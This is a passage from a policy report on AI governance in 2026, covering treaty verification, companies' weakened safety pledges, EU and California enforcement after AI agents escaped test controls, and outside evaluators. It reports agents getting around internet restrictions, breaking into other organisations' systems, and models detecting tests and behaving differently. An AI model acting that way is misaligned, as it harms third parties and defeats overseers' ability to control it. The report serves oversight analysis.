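Americans who object to a limit usually say it would give up their country's lead. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A limit would restrict the United States more than China, since it has more advanced chips and would have to leave more of them idle or use them for something else. But a lead protects a country only if its developers can control what they build, and in July OpenAI could not control models that were far from superintelligent. If both countries risk losing control, each benefits when the other holds back, although it also loses something by holding back itself. This argument depends on how likely loss of control is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely has good reason to prefer the lead.

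Then there is secret defection. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it, and they catch it with probability p. Cheating does not pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain equals the loss, a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If a government believes that the gain from superintelligence would be nine times the loss, the rate has to exceed 90%. The conditional treaty has no penalty for states, so a state caught cheating would face only a damaged reputation and whatever other countries decide to do. MIRI's treaty has a very large penalty, but a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Better verification reduces both problems. Even imperfect verification helps, because a state that has to hide its project must work more slowly and with fewer chips.

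An agreement could also concentrate power. Whoever controls the registry of chips and decides who may use them could favour some countries or suppress legitimate research. A network of national institutes spreads that power among countries but has the weak enforcement described above. Unlimited competition carries the same risk of concentration, because the winner might be a single company or government with no treaty to restrain it.

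The worry about power is greatest for a centralised project, in which one international laboratory does all the most advanced work. The case for it is that a laboratory with no rivals could spend an extra six months on a safety problem without falling behind. It could also concentrate its security on one site and give safety researchers access to the most capable models. But a single theft would expose everything, and if the laboratory's leaders were mistaken, no competitor would contradict them. Its members might also quarrel over who controlled the result, or one of them might seize it.

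*International Agreements on AI Safety* does not exempt joint laboratories from its treaty, which seems right. States could safely give one laboratory a monopoly only if they could already detect and stop everyone else's large training runs. In that case, they could also limit training without the laboratory and decide later whether to build one.

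## Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

Laws and treaties still leave frontier developers to set most of their own standards, so safety depends heavily on whether companies keep their promises. Most have published the safety documents they promised, but several leading developers have weakened their most burdensome promise, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

The principle-practice gap is the difference between what a framework requires and what people do and enforce. It was already a problem in AI ethics before anyone wrote a frontier safety framework.

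### Principles without enforcement

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, most published after 2016. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

This agreement was more limited than it looks from the numbers, because the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, what it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Both groups could endorse transparency, but only an audit would let an outsider check a company's claims. Jobin and colleagues studied documents, not behaviour, so they could not measure how far practice fell short. They did find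 it unclear who was supposed to enforce the principles.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why such agreement might change very little. AI guidelines had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics, but medicine does not rely on principles alone. He identified four things that doctors have and AI developers lacked:

- A common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to put the patient's interests first.
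- A long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct.
- Proven methods for turning principles into everyday practice.
- Legal and professional accountability, including the threat of losing one's licence.

He also cited a review of research on codes of ethics, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

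### Do Mittelstadt's reasons still hold?

The lack of a duty to the people at risk has changed least. Lawyers call someone with such a duty a fiduciary. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots as fiduciaries, gives doctors, lawyers, investment advisers and company officers as examples. An AI company's officers owe their duty to the company, which is close to the opposite of what Mittelstadt wanted. Even a duty to users would not be enough for catastrophic risks. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, the victims may never have used the model themselves.

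AI developers have adopted some professional norms since 2019. Most leading developers now accept that they should test for dangerous capabilities and publish a plan for handling them. Medical norms often improved after scandals, and the Hugging Face break-in may likewise improve AI norms. But these norms are new, and Anthropic withdrew one of the most important after less than three years.

Methods have improved too. A capability threshold with matching safeguards gives an engineer much more guidance than "avoid harm" does. But Mittelstadt wrote of "proven" methods, and nobody has proved that these prevent catastrophes. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares people with and without a model's help to measure how much more harm the model would let them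 do.

Accountability has changed most. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, and for about six years he was right. Now the European Union can fine developers for neglecting systemic risks, and California can fine large ones for violating their own frameworks. But individual AI researchers still have no licence to lose, so if their employer pressures them to cut corners, they can't reply, as a doctor could, that doing so might end their career.

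### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave, protecting model weights, and reporting what the models could and could not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their promises.

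A research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

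Companies did far better on some promises than on others. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

The 53% average is uncertain. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce such content and so had nothing to label. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. The 53% could also be too low, because a company may guard its model weights closely without publishing how. If all 16 companies had kept their promises on weights, the average would rise to about 62%.

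Vague promises were also hard to score. The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the promises' wording. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

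The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Six companies had still not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study later that year.

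The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index includes a later count for nine leading companies, though it mainly assesses their safety practices more broadly. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The evidence came from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? |
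|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) were thus about 16 months late. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection may be fair for some of the indicators, but Mistral had itself promised to publish a framework.

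Companies also have to implement the frameworks they publish. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own survey answer.

The grades are a poor measure of whether companies kept their word. Z.ai broke its promise to publish a framework but still ranked two places above xAI, which kept the same promise. One indicator covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which was never part of the Seoul commitments. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently.

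Small changes in letter grades also mean little. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, in which OpenAI had a C+. OpenAI has since dropped to a C, missing a C+ by only 0.02 points. The low grades for existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, are harder to dismiss. No company got better than a D+ in that category.

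### Secrecy or non-compliance?

Studies like these mostly score companies on what they disclose. Suppose one company has a strict programme for catching employees who might steal a model, but keeps it secret so that thieves can't study it, and another company has no programme. Both would score zero because neither has published anything.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can publish an impressive description of something it does badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. That assumption is less safe than it used to be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm their results. If that continues, companies' scores could fall without any change in their conduct, or stay high while their conduct gets worse.

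Asking companies directly helps a little. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. This was rather surprising, because California's law had since January required developers to report critical incidents. But companies can refuse to answer, and xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not respond to this one.

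Former employees, lawsuits and journalists can reveal what a company would not disclose. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases.

### The promises that companies weakened

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a much weaker commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

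Anthropic cited competition as its justification. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the dangerous models anyway, and the careful developer will lose its influence over how the technology develops.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A company with a large lead can pause without losing much and hardly needs a promise to do so. One of the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the company's favour, it changed the policy openly instead of keeping a pledge it no longer meant to honour, and its framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

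The reviewers found similar retreats at other companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

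Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. They would do it only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company has offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

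A company can narrow the gap between its principles and its practice by withdrawing a promise, but this makes no one safer. If a company deletes its pause pledge, a study that compares its behaviour only with the new policy will not count a failure to pause as a violation. Compliance studies therefore need to compare each policy with the previous version as well as with the company's behaviour.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

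### Costly restraint

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use and lost the contract. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company giving up revenue to keep a specific promise.

It also shows how hard such a promise is to monitor. In June an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how a customer used a model if its developer doesn't know.

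Companies also held back models and training in 2026. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

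OpenAI gave up more. After the two-week pause in August, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September another agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused further training, testing and use of its most capable models where these involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

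These decisions are good evidence that competitive pressure does not always override caution. A company that cared only about speed would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. The decisions are weaker evidence that voluntary promises work. Anthropic limited access to Mythos about six weeks after dropping its pause pledge, so it evidently did not need the pledge to show restraint. OpenAI's pauses in training came after its agents had escaped their controls. In each case, the company also decided for itself how long to hold back, and it could have decided differently without clearly breaking its word.

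### Which promises do companies keep?

The cases differ in how precise the promise was, whether it had a deadline, how much the company had to give up to keep it, and whether an outsider could tell if the company had kept it.

| Promise | Precise? | Deadline? | Cost to the company | Could an outsider tell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (White House) | Fairly | No | Very low | Yes | All 16 companies did |
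| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | February 2025 | Low | Yes | 12 had and 6 had not by late 2025 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | No | No | Moderate to high | Hardly | Average score of 17% |
| Empower safety teams (White House) | No | No | Moderate | Hardly | Evidence for 2 of 16 companies |
| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Partly | No | Very high | Partly | Withdrawn in 2026 |
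| Refuse autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Anthropic) | Fairly | No | A Pentagon contract | Only once the dispute was public | Kept in the dispute; use in the field unclear |

Companies mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and that anyone could check. This doesn't by itself show that visibility makes companies behave, because part of the pattern comes from how the studies score promises. A promise that nobody can check gets a low score whether or not the company kept it, so the 17% score for protecting model weights may reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

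The evidence is clearer that companies are more likely to keep promises that demand little of them. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, while a pause can make a company lose its position in the market. Most of the Seoul signatories published their frameworks, but the four highest-ranked companies in the index all weakened their pledges to pause. The main exception is the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic held to its limits. Those limits were specific enough that giving in would have been an obvious breach, and the whole industry was watching.

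Deadlines seem to help less when companies face no serious consequences for missing them. Mistral and Z.ai missed theirs by more than a year and only received bad grades. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for instance after six months. A pause pledge like this might name a test and a score, and require the company to stop training within 24 hours of a model reaching that score and tell a named authority the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some outside evaluators employee-like access, which could let them confirm that training had stopped.

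None of this reduces what a company would lose by pausing. A company under pressure could still rewrite its pledge the week before it applied, and California's law would not prevent that. A better pledge would require a year's notice before the company could weaken it. Competitors, customers and legislators would then have time to respond, and the company could not drop the pledge just as keeping it was about to hurt its business.

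## Are the binding rules enforced?

Developers cannot rewrite a statute as they can their own pledges, but this matters little unless somebody enforces the statute. By early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer, or ordered one to correct anything, under the EU's systemic-risk rules or California's SB 53. The European Commission had sent several rounds of questions. California had sued OpenAI, but under much older laws.

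### The EU's first steps

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. As Mondaq explains, it normally starts enforcement with a request for information. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects its safety duties. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can use its stronger powers and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Businesses that build on a model can also file complaints against its provider.

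Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about agents escaping from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says it was in October, citing unnamed people. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, also links the requests known by then to the escapes. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had already answered general questions about testing and monitoring when the Office sent OpenAI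 and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. Her account is the most direct, so the August requests were probably general.

In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. It also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

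Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Opening proceedings would start an investigation, and the Commission would still have to prove a breach before imposing a fine.

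The AI Act may be difficult to enforce over the Hugging Face attack, because it has exemptions for research and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The second model in OpenAI's test was already public. This may help the Commission, but it would still have to show that the duties for a public model extend to a private test with reduced safeguards.

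### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on 16 November. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes these main allegations:

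- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls.
- It missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
- It broke its own internal policies because it put growth ahead of safety.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

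No court has ruled on any of this. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls these "cyber incidents", a term that makes them sound more serious. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have done no harm outside the company.

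California makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone who relies on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

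Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI test its models safely, which would include using monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up the resulting profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

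OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office.

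The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. But it is a weak response to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own controls. The later safeguards are more relevant to whether the court needs to order new ones than to whether OpenAI broke the law in July.

### Why California used older laws

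In September, Bonta's office named SB 53 as one of its tools for holding AI developers accountable. But neither of the two claims in the complaint is brought under SB 53, and the title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets it base a claim on violations of other laws. LawAI expects California to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce another AI statute, on disclosing training data, because that statute has no enforcement provision of its own.

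The older laws probably fit the facts better. SB 53 does not directly forbid a reckless test, and the break-in might not count as an incident that OpenAI had to report. The state could argue that OpenAI violated its own framework, but a company can often dispute what its framework requires. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it.

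The older laws also offer better remedies for preventing another escape. SB 53's penalty is a fine, whereas a court that finds a nuisance can order the company to stop it.

The $2,500 penalty looks tiny beside SB 53's $1 million maximum, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be:

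80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million customers who had seen a misleading statement, the same formula would give $5 billion. A court is unlikely to go that far, but California courts have counted individual communications before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising.

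Public nuisance is the riskier claim. California won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, who eventually settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could likewise argue that software testing is a matter for legislators. California can reply that it objects to break-ins, which have never been lawful.

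### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is conducting an inquiry that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

An industry-wide inquiry avoids OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out. But under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, then can seek penalties if the company violates it. Like California, the FTC would be applying a general ban on deception, because no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers.

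### An older test: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing an audit mandate, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

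In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers (less than 5%) and the notices for candidates from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might use one it considers exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers could not calculate a compliance rate.

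The city did little better when it checked compliance itself. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported finding at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about these tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

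Illinois's audit law for frontier developers avoids part of this problem. Computing power and revenue determine who is covered, which leaves a company less room to exempt itself than a judgment about how much a tool assists a manager. The law also applies to so few companies that an official could check every one, but this won't help much if officials don't know what to look for. New York City's officials reviewed the same websites as the state's auditors and found far fewer problems.

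### How large must a penalty be?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the developer would take in about every 13 minutes.

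Suppose a company facing a maximum EU fine of $1.2 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a required safety measure. A chance of about 8.3% of receiving that fine would be enough to deter it, because 8.3% of $1.2 billion is about $100 million. The $1 million state penalty would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The state would have to prove at least 100 separate violations for the penalties to equal the gain.

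A large fine can still have little effect if the regulator rarely detects a breach. In New York City's review, officials found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17. With a detection rate of one in 17, the expected value of the EU's maximum fine falls to:

$1.2 billion ÷ 17 ≈ $71 million

That is less than a day's revenue, and the developer would break the rule. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, which lowers the expected fine further.

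These figures leave out consequences that can hurt a company more than a fine. An order that stopped all sales for a month would cost the developer about $3.3 billion in revenue. A court could take away the profits from the breach, as California wants to do with OpenAI, which would reduce the incentive to break the rule again. The company could also lose customers, employees and the confidence of investors. OpenAI paused work and strengthened its safeguards before any authority had penalised it, so comparing fines with revenue can't fully explain how companies behave.

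Fines and reputational damage will not deter a company from skipping a test if no one would notice, so inspections are most valuable for detecting such breaches.

### Why enforcement is weak

No fines have been issued under the frontier laws, partly because the laws are new and partly for reasons that will last longer. The AI Office has had its powers for four months and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the absence of fines proves little by itself.

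*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, depending on the EU's 2027 budget, which would bring those two teams to 110 people if all the new staff joined them. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, although it would be easier to build cases against the 30 or so companies that owed training summaries, because a missing document is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

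**Expertise and access.** Officials need to know which questions to ask and how to recognise a bad answer. Pour Demain, other organisations and several researchers warn in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding EU duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. The AI Office can at least evaluate models itself. California says it still lacks detailed information about the 80 losses of control, more than six weeks after its subpoena.

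Companies have some say in whether the rules cover them. Employers in New York City can decide that the law doesn't cover their hiring tool, and a frontier developer in Europe can argue that its experiment was exempt research. Officials can also choose not to enforce a rule. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so if he decides that a case is too weak or too expensive, nobody else can bring it.

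After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". The Commission was evidently willing to fine an American company, but a case against OpenAI or Anthropic could start another dispute with Washington.

California sued OpenAI even though the state needs the AI industry's money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this funding helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta had political support for acting. In September, he and 24 other attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, with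 states free to pass and enforce stricter laws.

Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone in Europe for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027, so if the Commission opened formal proceedings in January, they would still fall within that period.

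## Who checks AI companies from outside, and how independent are they?

Regulators learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Outside evaluators, who test a company's models or examine its safety practices, can check some of this information, but they usually need the company's permission to see unreleased models or internal records. This probably limits their independence more than money does.

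### Testing, auditing and investigating

Anyone can test what a released model can do through its public interface, as far as the developer's terms of use allow, but the model's safeguards may hide its most dangerous abilities. When METR (2026), an American non-profit, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on the evaluation before publication.

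An audit checks whether a company's statements about safety are true. Many of these statements are about the company more than the model, and testing the model can't verify them. No such test can establish, for example, whether a developer monitors every agent its staff run. An auditor therefore needs internal documents and people who will answer questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's claims about the dangers of automating AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

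To establish what went wrong in an incident, investigators need to read the agents' transcripts and talk to the staff who ran the agents. Finding the cause may also require records of how the company trained the model. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

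Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is inadequate. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to an alert. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The Hugging Face incident is an example of harm before release.

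### AVERI's four assurance levels

An audit can be anything from a week of tests to years of inspection, so a company can advertise one without revealing how thorough it was. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish audits by thoroughness. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute and wrote the proposal with more than 30 other researchers.

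- **Level 1** is roughly current practice. Outsiders carry out limited tests over a fixed period with restricted access to the model.
- **Levels 2 and 3** are intermediate steps, with deeper access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be reliable enough for a treaty between states.

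METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like Level 1. The highest level is far beyond anything evaluators do today. The incident at OpenAI suggests one reason, which is that an auditor at that level would have to account for possible deception by the models as well as by the company.

AVERI campaigns for independent audits of AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Some of its donors work at leading AI companies. Brundage, its founder, sees them as insiders who want more accountability. That is plausible, but a body that decides what counts as a good audit should ideally not need their money.

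### Who the evaluators are

METR tests how well models can work without supervision and examines the risk that people lose control of them. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Earlier in 2026 it also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the removals it notes, none of the four companies removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but without the statement they wouldn't know whether METR was satisfied.

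Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and selling it to a company that Apollo examines would create a conflict of interest. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, develops tools for understanding how models behave. None of these organisations has a general legal right to enter an AI company, so their access depends on agreements that the company can decline to make or renew.

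Taxpayers fund government institutes, so these institutes don't depend on AI companies for income. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. Both rely on developers to give them access voluntarily.

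#### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that only a set of American organisations could use it. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports, citing Politico, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

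That is a reasonable concern about a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But a delay could leave AISI too little time to test a model before its release, and it would deprive other countries of a second opinion. American reviewers may also be under more pressure to approve an American model.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is, The Indian Express reported. AISI has more money than any non-profit evaluator, but a foreign government can ask companies to deny it access.

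### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

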